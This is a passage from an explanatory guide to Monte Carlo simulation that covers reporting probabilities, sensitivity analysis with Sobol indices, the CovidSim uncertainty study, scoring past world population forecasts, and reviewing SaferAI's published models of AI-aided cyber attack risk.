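Juul and colleagues report that, "given this model", the risk of Danish hospitals receiving 200 or more new patients in a day was less than 50%. Including the phrase is good practice, but it leaves out the most important condition, which is that the curves assumed Danes would stop social distancing altogether. This was meant as a worst case, and a reader who saw only the percentage would not know that.

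A probability from a simulation should therefore come with the assumptions that could change it most. For the partnership, the analyst might write:

> In a model where only unrepaired disputes end a partnership, about 26% of draws give this partnership a less than even chance of lasting five years. One expert supplied the ranges for disputes and repairs. We assumed that all values in each range were equally likely and that disputes and repairs were unrelated. If the pairs that quarrel most are also the worst at making up, the figure is 38%.

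This takes four sentences instead of one number, but the reader learns what the 26% depends on and how much a different assumption would change it.

Readers also take the number of digits as a sign of how much to trust a figure. Vehtari (2020), in *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report*, considers two significant digits enough for most purposes, and often prefers one. In an example on summer temperatures in northern Finland, the software gives a warming trend of 0.01927743 degrees a year. The 90% range is about 0.7 to 3.2 degrees a century, so Vehtari would report 2.0 degrees a century, or "1 to 3 degrees" with a probability of 80%. The estimated chance that summers are warming is about 99%. Estimating one more digit accurately would take 64 times as many draws and make little practical difference.

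A printed digit should pass two tests. It should stay the same, or change by at most one, when the analyst repeats the simulation with a new seed, and it should be meaningful given how uncertain the inputs are. PBL calls printing digits that fail the second test "hyper precision". With a million runs, all three digits of 25.7% pass the first test, and they are useful for comparing versions of the model. But the inputs are too uncertain to justify that much precision, so the analyst should tell the partners "about a quarter".

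## Finding which assumptions drive the result

The two partners might ask what would change the answer of "about a quarter". Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input or assumption changes a model's result. The analyst can use it to find where better evidence would help most and which guesses hardly matter.

### Changing one input at a time

The most common method changes one input at a time from a central case and holds the others fixed. For the partnership, the central case is a dispute chance d of 0.30 and a repair chance r of 0.70, which gives a yearly chance of ending of 0.09. Raising d to 0.5 increases this to 0.15, and lowering r to 0.4 increases it to 0.18. Making both changes together increases it to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30, which is more than the 0.24 obtained by adding the separate increases of 0.06 and 0.09 to the central value.

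The extra 0.06 comes from an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Being bad at repair does more damage to partners who quarrel often, because they have more quarrels to repair. Tests that vary one input at a time miss interactions because they hold the other input at its central value. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that interactions occur even in a formula as simple as quantity times price. They reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing a company's freedom to delay or abandon an investment, and found that the field relied heavily on one-at-a-time tests.

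The more inputs a model has, the smaller the share of possible input combinations that one-at-a-time tests can explore. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, represent all possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. One-at-a-time tests stay inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills 0.25% of the space.

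Changing one input at a time is popular partly because any change in the result can be traced to that input. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that analysts also avoid varying all the inputs together because doing so can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) quotes the economist Edward Leamer's remark that analysts rarely use the fuller methods because "their honesty seems destructive".

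### Sharing out the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, as a Monte Carlo simulation already does, and then works out how much of the outcome's variance each one accounts for. The usual measures are Sobol indices. For an outcome Y and an input X, the first-order index is

First-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every possible value of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. It equals the fraction of Y's variance that learning the true value of X would remove, on average.

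The total index adds every interaction that involves X:

Total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the true value of every input except X. An input with a total index near zero can safely stay fixed.

The partnership's yearly chance of ending is d times the chance of a failed repair, 1 − r. Both average 0.30. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which gives 0.0133 for d and 0.0300 for the chance of a failed repair. The calculation then has three parts:

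- With r fixed, the average yearly chance of ending is 0.30 × (1 − r). The variance of this average is 0.30² × 0.0300, or 0.0027.
- With d fixed, the average is 0.30 × d, which has a variance of 0.30² × 0.0133, or 0.0012.
- The interaction contributes the product of the two variances, 0.0004.

The total variance is 0.0043, so repair accounts for 63% of it, disputes for 28% and their interaction for 9%. The total indices are 72% for repair and 37% for disputes. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

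The shares change if the analyst asks about a different result from the same model:

| Result | Repair alone | Disputes alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of ending | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Five-year survival chance | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Whether that chance is below one half | 38% | 23% | 39% |

The interaction is much larger in the last row because poor odds usually require both frequent disputes and poor repair. For a threshold like this, Kozlova and Yeomans also describe Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the runs into successes and failures and compares their inputs. In the draws that give the partnership worse than even odds, r averages 0.53 and d averages 0.39, compared with 0.76 and 0.27 in the other draws.

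Most models are too complicated for exact formulas, so analysts estimate the indices from simulation runs. A common scheme needs N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often a thousand or more. With N at 1,000, the partnership's two inputs require 4,000 runs, while a model with 940 inputs requires 942,000. If a model also includes chance events, the analyst can use a nested simulation, as in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), and average the runs at each set of input values before estimating the indices.

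### What to measure first

Based on these shares, repair is the better choice if the analyst has time to investigate only one input. Records of how often similar partners made up after a quarrel would probably narrow the range of results more than records of how often they quarrelled.

The 63% is an average over the values of r the analyst might find, and a particular value could reduce the variance by more or less than that, or even increase it. If r turned out to be 1, no uncertainty about the yearly chance of ending would remain. If it turned out to be 0.4, the variance would rise from 0.0043 to 0.0048, because the number of disputes would still be unknown and each dispute would be more likely to end the relationship. The effort needed to collect the data also matters. An analyst who can get good dispute records in an afternoon, but repair records only after a year of interviews, should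 start with the disputes.

The best input to measure can also depend on the date being estimated. SPI-M-O (2020), the group of epidemic modellers advising the UK government, described an analysis of a model that estimated daily infections. Two inputs, the death rate among infected people and the sensitivity of antibody tests, accounted for over 90% of the variance in the estimate for 22 March 2020. For 7 August they accounted for 15% to 17%, although they were still the largest contributors.

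### Narrow ranges make inputs look unimportant

Because d and the chance of a failed repair have the same mean, repair ranks above disputes only because the expert was less sure about it and gave it a wider range, 0.6 compared with 0.4 for disputes. The ratio of the squared widths is 2.25, which is also the ratio of 63% to 28%.

Suppose the expert had been overconfident about repair and put r between 0.6 and 0.8. Repair would then account for 19% of the variance and disputes for 78%, so the analyst would study disputes. The expert's overconfidence would have made repair look like a poor subject for research by making its range too narrow.

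One precaution is to recalculate the shares with different input distributions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) proposes giving each input a wide distribution, with more probability near the best estimate, and then checking how the shares change when the distributions do. If all gaps between disputes are treated as equally likely, instead of all yearly chances of a dispute, repair accounts for 52% of the variance, disputes for 36% and their interaction for 12%. The ranking stays the same under this change, but not under the narrower range for repair.

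Dependent inputs cause a different problem. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that Sobol indices require independent inputs and an outcome that is a single number. If the most quarrelsome partners are always the worst at repair, knowing disputes (d) is enough to work out repair (r), and vice versa, so each input has a first-order index of 100%. Shapley effects avoid this double counting. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) notes that they can divide the variance among inputs even when those inputs are dependent. An input's Shapley effect is the extra variance it explains when it is learned, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. With perfect dependence, disputes and repair get 50% each.

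### Varying the assumptions as well as the values

An analyst can define several alternatives for a distribution, a dependence or an equation and run the model with every combination. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recommends including scenarios in a single analysis this way, because separate analyses miss the interactions between them. The table gives the share of draws with worse than even odds for each combination of three of the partnership's assumptions. The results in the last column also include a 2% yearly chance that one partner leaves for an unrelated reason.

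| Equally likely values | Disputes and repair | No unrelated departures | With unrelated departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a dispute | Independent | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| Yearly chance of a dispute | Most quarrelsome repair worst | 38.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap between disputes | Independent | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Gap between disputes | Most quarrelsome repair worst | 20.9% | 25.2% |

Changing the distribution moves the figure by about 18 points on average, compared with 12 for the dependence and 5 for the equation. The analyst should therefore first ask the mediator whether long gaps between quarrels are common, and can leave the risk of illness until later. This comparison doesn't require a probability for each setting.

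### The CovidSim study

CovidSim is an epidemic model from Imperial College London that simulates individual people in households, schools and workplaces. The Imperial team used it for Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, which helped shift UK policy towards suppressing the virus. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the model's predictions depended on its inputs.

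The model had 940 input numbers, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used to simulate Covid-19. Edeling and colleagues chose 60 to vary, partly on the Imperial team's advice. They grouped these by whether they described interventions, the disease or geography, and ran three exploratory rounds. In the final round, they varied the 19 inputs that had proved influential enough for closer sampling, drawing each independently from a uniform distribution.

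Testing every combination of three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. Edeling and colleagues instead used an adaptive method, which starts with one value for each input and fits a simple approximation to the model. It then tries new values and adds points where the approximation is most wrong, so it uses few runs on inputs that hardly matter. The approximation still yields an outcome distribution and Sobol indices, even though the points are not random.

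The study used two scenarios, with 3,000 runs each. In both, schools closed and social distancing began when weekly intensive care cases rose above one threshold, and these measures ended when cases fell below another. R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases that start and end the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
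| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Variance from all 19 inputs acting singly | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Variance from the three leading inputs | About 50% | About 67% |
| Relative spread of output divided by that of inputs | 3.13 | 1.99 |

The three most influential inputs were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* notes that only the latent period is biological, while the other two depend on policy and human behaviour. Household compliance with quarantine was also among the more influential inputs.

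In *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021) found something similar in another epidemic model, where the public's uptake of the measures was crucial. The two studies shared two researchers but used different models. The result is a problem for simulating social systems, because behaviour is usually harder to measure than biology.

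Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average over the varied inputs was almost twice that, and there was a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as Report 9 predicted. The distributions for both scenarios still fitted the actual deaths poorly. Predicted deaths were clearly too low in the stricter scenario, and the simulated epidemic took off too late in both. Edeling and colleagues tried thresholds estimated from hospital data, which made little difference. Their analysis had held R0 and the starting conditions fixed, and they concluded that changing these would help more.

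### How far to trust the ranking

CovidSim's amplification ratio of 3.13 is the relative spread of the output divided by the average relative spread of the inputs, when all 19 vary at once. It is a reason for caution about the inputs' combined uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model is overly sensitive to small changes in a single input. A plain product of eight independent inputs with the same relative spread would have a ratio of about 3, although a 1% change in any one of them would change the product by only 1%. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020), a statement from the Dutch institute where some of the researchers worked, says that the model amplified adjustments to its inputs by up to 300%, which is easy to misread as the effect of changing one input.

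The CWI statement also says that the researchers adjusted inputs by up to 20%. That was true of all seven geographic inputs in the final round, but not of the three leading inputs:

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts remaining under social distancing | 25% | 15% to 35% |
| Delay before isolation | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days |
| Latent period | 4.59 days | 3 to 6 days |
| Seven geographic inputs | Various | 20% either side of default |

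The geographic inputs had comparatively little effect in the study. They may matter less, but their narrower ranges would also have reduced their measured effect. Edeling and colleagues admit that 20% was their own choice and could just as well have been 15%. The range for the isolation delay is centred on 2 days rather than the default of 1, which may explain part of the rise in average deaths. And because the researchers chose the 60 inputs largely by judgement, some of the other 880 may matter too.

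### The modellers' side

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that Report 9 contained little sensitivity analysis because CovidSim took too much computing for extensive tests in the time available (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). The team therefore concentrated on R0 and the thresholds for starting and ending measures. With more time, he said, it would have tried more values for the effectiveness of social distancing and household quarantine. Edeling and colleagues later found that social distancing was one of the most influential inputs.

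Even for R0, the range was too narrow. Report 9 tried values from 2.0 to 2.6, but the team later estimated 2.8 to 3 from hospital data for the week before lockdown. Ferguson says the higher R0 had little effect on the predictions for milder policies. It mattered more for suppression, because only the most intensive policy in the report could be expected to make the epidemic shrink at that R0.

Ferguson stands by the report's main conclusion, that milder policies would overwhelm hospitals many times over. It would have held even if only 0.3% of infected people died, about a third of the team's estimate, and simpler models gave very similar results. Ferguson also stresses that Report 9 explored scenarios rather than forecasting, and Edeling and colleagues accept that it never claimed it would match the deaths of the following months. A conclusion can be much less sensitive to the assumptions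 than the numbers behind it are, so an analyst should test how the assumptions affect the decision as well as the death toll. For the business partners, that means checking which assumptions would change their choice of lease.

SPI-M-O preferred to compare models from several groups, and thought that this largely made up for the lack of formal sensitivity analysis. Such comparisons can reveal coding errors and disagreements about data. Ferguson told a committee of the UK Parliament that differences between groups' results usually came from their parameter estimates, not the models themselves. But comparing models can't expose an assumption that they all share. According to Ferguson, very few epidemic models were built to predict how people would change their behaviour as the danger grew, and Report 9 left such changes out altogether. SPI-M-O listed adherence to the rules among its main concerns,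 but had not yet estimated how much it could change the results.

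## Checking a simulation against what happened

Comparing a simulation with actual events sometimes exposes a mistaken assumption that every model shares. An analyst can run some checks before anyone uses the results and others on past records, but must wait until the forecast date to run the rest.

### Before anyone uses the results

The analyst first needs to check that the program calculates correctly by testing it on more than one case with a known answer. With the dispute chance d fixed at 0.30 and the repair chance r at 0.70, the partnership program should give a five-year survival of 62.4%. When r is 1, it should give 100% for any value of d. Suppose the programmer has simulated four years instead of five. With 10,000 simulated partnerships, the first test gives about 68.6%, far outside the sampling margin of one percentage point. The second still gives 100%, so it would not reveal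 the mistake on its own.

The next check is to ask an expert whether individual runs could happen. FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model failed this test. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, lets readers check its 2001 population forecast this way by plotting nine of the 2,000 simulated paths, because the percentile curves are much smoother than any real population's path. Lutz, Sanderson and Andruchowitz point out in *Moving Frontiers in Population Forecasting and Aging* (2017) that birth rates don't fall from more than six children per woman to about two children within a year or two. A run with such a fall would show that the model links one year to the next incorrectly.

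### From expert ranges to world population

Population is a good subject for the later checks because it depends on what people decide about children and migration, and because forecasters have published probabilities for it since the 1990s. *Doubling of World Population Unlikely* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 1997) used ranges for 2030–35 that a group of demographers had agreed on and thought would cover 90% of possible futures. For fertility, the average number of children per woman, the range was 2.0 to 4.0 in Africa, 1.5 to 3.0 in China and its neighbours, and 1.3 to 2.1 in Europe. For life expectancy, the range was a rise of one to three years per decade in rich countries, and anything from a fall of two years to a rise of four per decade in sub-Saharan Africa. For migration, the range for North America was a gain of zero to two million people a year.

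Lutz and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each range. The 90% range for African fertility extends one child either side of 3.0. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle, the standard deviation is 1/1.645, or 0.61 children. For each run, they drew a value for 2030–35 and changed the rate in a straight line from its current level to that value. They then calculated the population from these rates using cohort-component projection, a standard method that moves every age group forward five years at a time, subtracts deaths, and adds births and migrants.

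The forecasters also had to decide whether the 13 regions would vary together. In 1997 they made 1,000 runs for each of four combinations of perfect and zero correlation, across regions and within them, and merged all 4,000. In *The End of World Population Growth* (2001), Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov instead set the correlation between regions at 0.7 for fertility and 0.9 for life expectancy. They argued that media and contraceptive technology spread around the world, but that life expectancy is more closely correlated because medicine and new diseases spread even faster and fertility depends more on local norms and religion.

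Lutz and colleagues chose those two numbers by argument because the regions had too little data to estimate them. They did test the correlation between fertility and life expectancy within a region, by comparing the United Nations' 1988 projections for 13 countries with later estimates. The errors in fertility and life expectancy had a correlation of 0.26, which was not significantly different from zero, so they used zero. But with 13 countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

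| | 1997 forecast | 2001 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Two-thirds chance that population doesn't double by 2100 | About 85% chance that growth ends before 2100 |
| Median for 2050 | 10.0 billion | 8.8 billion |
| Interval for 2050 | 8.1 to 11.9 billion (95%) | 7.4 to 10.4 billion (80%) |

The correlation between regions strongly affected the width of the intervals. In the 2001 forecast, the 80% interval for 2100 was 6.5 billion people wide. Setting the correlation to zero for fertility and 0.7 for life expectancy narrowed it to 4.0 billion but hardly changed the chance that growth would end by 2100.

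### Testing a method on the past

In a backtest, the analyst fits the model to data up to some past date, forecasts the following period and compares the forecast with what happened. An analyst with records of two-owner firms from 2005 to 2020 could estimate d and r from the first ten years and forecast the last five. Splitting the records at random would be a weaker test, because the analyst could fit the model to some firms' records from a recession and then test it on other firms in the same recession.

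Backtesting is difficult when experts supply the inputs, because they already know what happened. The analyst can instead compare experts' old forecasts with the outcomes. The US National Research Council did this for United Nations population projections, and Lutz and colleagues made their regional intervals at least as wide as those past errors implied. IIASA's *2001 Probabilistic Population Projections* describes this minimum width as a safeguard against experts who underestimate uncertainty. For world population in 2050, the Council's 95% interval was about as wide as the 80% interval from Lutz and colleagues.

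The United Nations later adopted a method that relies more on data to estimate uncertainty. It models past changes in each country's fertility and life expectancy, using data from all the other countries too, and then simulates futures with similar variation. *World population stabilization unlikely this century*, published in 2014, reported an 80% chance that the population in 2100 would be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion. That interval is 2.7 billion wide, less than half the width of the expert-based one. The paper also concluded that growth would probably not end this century, which contradicted the 2001 forecast.

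Forecasting from data still requires judgement. In a 1999 paper defending expert opinion, which the 2017 volume reprints, Lutz and colleagues compared published forecasts of the US population around 2065. One forecaster had produced two in the same year with the same kind of statistical model. The 95% interval was 270 to 611 million when the model used the population itself, and 551 to 836 million when it used the logarithm of the population. The past data had not determined which version to use, so somebody had to choose.

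### Scoring the forecast for 2025

Once the outcomes are known, the simplest measure is interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. For 80% intervals, coverage should be about 80%, just as it should for individual experts' ranges. But coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could reach 80% by giving very wide intervals eight times out of ten and very narrow ones the other two times.

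A proper scoring rule prevents this, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is the interval score, for which lower is better:

Score = width of the interval + (2/a) × distance by which the outcome misses it

Here a is the probability that the interval leaves out. For an 80% interval, a is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the miss. Raising the upper end by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the score for width, but reduces the penalty by 0.10 when the outcome lies above the new upper end. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of lying above the upper end, as it should for an 80% interval.

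The main 2001 forecast of world population in 2025 had a median of 7.83 billion and an 80% interval from 7.22 to 8.46 billion. The United Nations (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and it was only slightly higher a year later. The outcome is inside the interval, so the score is the interval's width, 1.24 billion.

The version without correlation in fertility had an interval from 7.46 to 8.16 billion, and the outcome was just above it. If the population in 2025 was 8.20 billion, this version scores 0.70 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.10, which is better than the main forecast. If the population was 8.23 billion, this version scores 0.70 + 10 × 0.07 = 1.40, which is worse. The ranking depends on a difference of 30 million people, about half a year's growth, so this outcome gives almost no evidence about which correlation was right.

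A single outcome can rarely refute a broad distribution. If forecasters make their 80% intervals twice as wide as necessary, and the distributions are normal, each interval will contain the outcome 99% of the time, so one hit hardly distinguishes excessive caution from good calibration. A miss is a little more informative, since it happens 20% of the time with well-calibrated intervals and 52% of the time with intervals half as wide as they should be. Even with ten independent 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right 12% of the time. One outcome is strong evidence only against a confident forecast, such as the Princeton model's 98–99% chance of a Hillary Clinton win.

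The other early forecasts had mixed results. The 1997 forecast gave a median world population of 7.9 billion for 2020, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 8.3 billion, and the United Nations now estimates about 7.9 billion. A 2011 update from the same group gave 2027 as the median date for reaching 8 billion, with a 60% interval from 2024 to 2033. The United Nations marked the day in November 2022, close to the early edge of what the forecasters considered likely. They had given an 83% chance to the period from 2022 to 2035 and at least 10% to later dates, which left at most 7% for earlier dates.

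The 2001 median for 2025 was about 0.4 billion too low. The United Nations' 1996 medium projection of 8.04 billion was closer. Lutz and colleagues noted in 2001 that their median was almost identical to the projections of the United Nations, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau until 2045, so all four had much the same error.

### Right totals from wrong inputs

Most of the people alive in 2025 were already alive in 2001, so the world total is a weak test of experts' expectations about future births. The regional figures and the inputs are a better test. In the table, the regional populations come from a version of the 2001 forecast that started from slightly higher fertility, and the other inputs are those listed by IIASA. The last column gives rounded United Nations estimates.

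| Quantity | 2001 median | 80% interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of China region, 2025 | 1.61 billion | 1.49 to 1.72 billion | About 1.6 billion |
| Children per woman in China | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 | About 1.0 |
| Population of sub-Saharan Africa, 2025 | 1.00 billion | 0.87 to 1.13 billion | About 1.2 billion |
| Life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa, 2010–15 | 44 years | About 41 to 47 years | High fifties |

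The 2001 forecast of the China region's population in 2025 was almost exactly right, although Chinese fertility has fallen far below the experts' range. The fertility error will take decades to show fully in the total population. The median forecast for the region, which includes Vietnam and other neighbours, was 1.25 billion in 2100. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the United Nations now expects China alone to fall from 1.4 billion people to 633 million by that year. Checking only the 2025 population would therefore have missed the problem in the part of the forecast that now looks worst.

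The experts expected AIDS to reduce life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa, but life expectancy rose as treatment spread. The United Nations had been pessimistic too, cutting its forecast of Botswana's life expectancy in 2010–15 from 60 years to 32 between its 1996 and 2002 assessments. Fertility in Africa also fell more slowly than forecasters had expected. The region's population is now above the forecast's 80% interval, which helps explain why its world total was too low.

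These four rows are too few and too closely related to give a meaningful coverage rate. They do show that the forecasters underestimated how far two important inputs could move, and both ranges came from careful expert argument.

### Objections and replies

The demographer Ronald Lee criticised the 1997 method for drawing straight lines between present and future rates, which might make the results too certain. Lutz and colleagues replied with a mathematical proof for a simplified case and 1,000 runs with Austrian data. They found that, after the first years, straight lines gave more spread than a model with yearly fluctuations. They still switched to yearly fluctuations in 2001, partly to avoid the argument. The change was also worthwhile because a simulated history without a single baby boom would fail the plausibility check.

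Another objection is that experts may not be able to tell a 90% range from an 85% or 95% one. Lutz and colleagues tested all three readings of the same Austrian ranges and found the differences small enough that "roughly 90 percent" was precise enough. This reply is less convincing, because reading a range as 85% instead of 95% makes each input's standard deviation 36% larger, which matters if the forecast's main purpose is to show how uncertain the future is.

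Lutz and colleagues accepted that experts tend to expect recent trends to continue. After the oil price collapsed in the 1980s, leading energy experts kept forecasting large rises until 1992. Lutz and colleagues proposed asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers and making them defend their views in a group. Both proposals are sensible, but the forecasts for African life expectancy and Chinese fertility had ranges, and the outcomes still fell well outside them.

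Their best argument is that the alternatives also depend on judgement, as the two US forecasts show. The statistical method's estimates have also changed substantially. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

A revision from 30% to 80% doesn't prove that the 30% was wrong. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, today's probability equals the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each is. A 30% probability can therefore rise to 80% in as many as 37.5% of cases (30/80).

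### The newest projections

The United Nations' current probability that world population will peak this century is close to the 85% that Lutz and colleagues published in 2001. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't test either forecast against what happened. The forecasts also differ on the size and timing of the peak. The 2001 median peaked at 9.0 billion around 2070, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a population of 10.2 billion in 2100.

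Fertility has continued to fall, from a world average of 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in the 2024 revision, according to IISD, a policy institute. Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports a new paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, who estimate 2.2 or lower for 2026 and expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) is closer to the United Nations projection. In its central scenario, the population peaks around 2080 and declines by just 2.4% by 2100.

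How these projections turn out will eventually help us compare the earlier methods. A population of 10.2 billion in 2100 would fall within both the expert-based interval of 2001 (5.6 to 12.1 billion) and the United Nations' interval of 2014 (9.6 to 12.3 billion). If the population instead peaks at 9 billion in 2056, the 2100 figure will fall below the United Nations' interval, and the wider expert-based interval will look like a much better forecast.

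### Forecasts that change behaviour

Suppose the business partners learn that they have a 34.5% chance of breaking up within five years, and hire a mediator. If they stay together, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and helped them avoid a breakup. The analyst can avoid this confusion by publishing one forecast for partners who hire a mediator and another for those who don't, then scoring only the one whose condition was met. The other stays untested, as did the scenarios in Report 9 that assumed no strong measures against Covid-19, because the UK took such measures.

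Ordinary probabilistic population forecasts mix all possible policies together, so a government can't use them to see what a particular policy would do. Lutz and colleagues propose a related method, conditional forecasts, which fix the effect of the policy, such as half a child fewer per woman, and keep the full uncertainty about mortality and migration. A bank with 100 two-owner firms could also measure the effect of the forecast itself by showing the forecasts to a random half of the firms and comparing break-ups in the two groups.

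### Outcomes that lie decades away

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the forecaster can also publish distributions for quantities observable sooner, which for population are yearly births, deaths and migration in each region. Life expectancy data would have revealed the error about Africa by the 2010s. For the partnership, the analyst can record each year whether a serious dispute occurred and whether the partners repaired it, instead of waiting five years to see if they are still together.

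These observations can also update the inputs. The analyst gives each draw of d and r a weight equal to the probability it gave to what happened, so a year with one repaired dispute gives each draw the weight d × r. Under the starting assumptions, this has the following effect:

| After one year | Mean d | Mean r | Yearly chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.090 |
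| No dispute | 0.281 | 0.700 | 0.084 |
| One repaired dispute | 0.344 | 0.743 | 0.089 |

When partners quarrel and make up, it is evidence that they quarrel more often and are better at making up than expected. The two effects almost cancel, so the estimated chance that the partnership will end hardly changes, even though both inputs do. An analyst who recorded only that the partnership survived would learn much less about it.

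Updating the starting data isn't enough if the long-term assumptions are wrong. IIASA's *Population Projections* explains that the 2007 revision added new data but kept the 2001 assumptions about future fertility, mortality and migration. The forecasters didn't replace their assumption about African mortality until the 2011 update, when they adopted the United Nations' rates because the AIDS epidemic had become less severe. A forecaster who revises the inputs should keep the old version, because scoring only the latest one would hide the earlier mistakes. IIASA has left its 2001 assumptions and all 2,000 simulated world populations available for download, so anyone can still score them.

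## Judging a published simulation: AI-aided cyber attacks

A reader can review a published simulation in the order its makers built it, from the definition of the outcome to the wording of the conclusions. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of AI-aided cyber attacks in December 2025. They are good models to practise on because most of the estimates of AI's effect are opinions, and the modellers gave enough detail for others to check their work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

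### Six steps from a scenario to a range of damages

The modellers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

They then split each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, because an attack fails if any step fails.

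The third step is a baseline without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the best guesses are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack. These multiply to $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, each with a best guess between 50% and 90%.

Next, the modellers need something they can measure in any AI system, so they use two sets of about 40 hacking tasks each, Cybench and BountyBench. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates.

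The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, estimating ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay within that range. The process followed the IDEA protocol, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

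For the other eight scenarios, the modellers got estimates from five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each playing a different kind of security expert. This AI panel also estimated the ransomware scenario, so the modellers could compare its estimates with the human panel's. One human expert checked all the AI panel's estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The table gives the AI panel's figures for ransomware against smaller firms, with 90% ranges in brackets.

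| | Baseline best guess | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected yearly damage | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

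### What the outcome covers

Expected yearly damage in dollars is a clear outcome, but it is an average. The simulation's single loop draws uncertain parameters and leaves out chance variation, so the ranges show how unsure the experts are about average damage. Damage in actual years would vary more. In the ransomware scenario, chance variation makes little difference to the number of successful attacks, which would be about 128 a year, give or take 11. But sabotage of a power grid might cause no damage in most years and billions of dollars in one.

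The summary of the method paper says the models can produce claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Without a second loop for chance, they can support a claim about how likely it is that *expected* damage exceeds some amount, but not one about actual damage. Murray and colleagues chose the single loop for simplicity and list the second one as a possible extension.

The choice of scenarios also affects the main result. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers appreciably, so finding that it helped in seven of the nine is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general. They also acknowledge that the nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk.

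### Splitting a risk or asking for the total

Splitting a risk into steps gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer. It also shows which step limits attackers, and it suits benchmarks that test narrow skills. But Murray and colleagues point out that a list of steps leaves out routes an expert might have considered without naming them. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so their combined answers may not describe any coherent attack.

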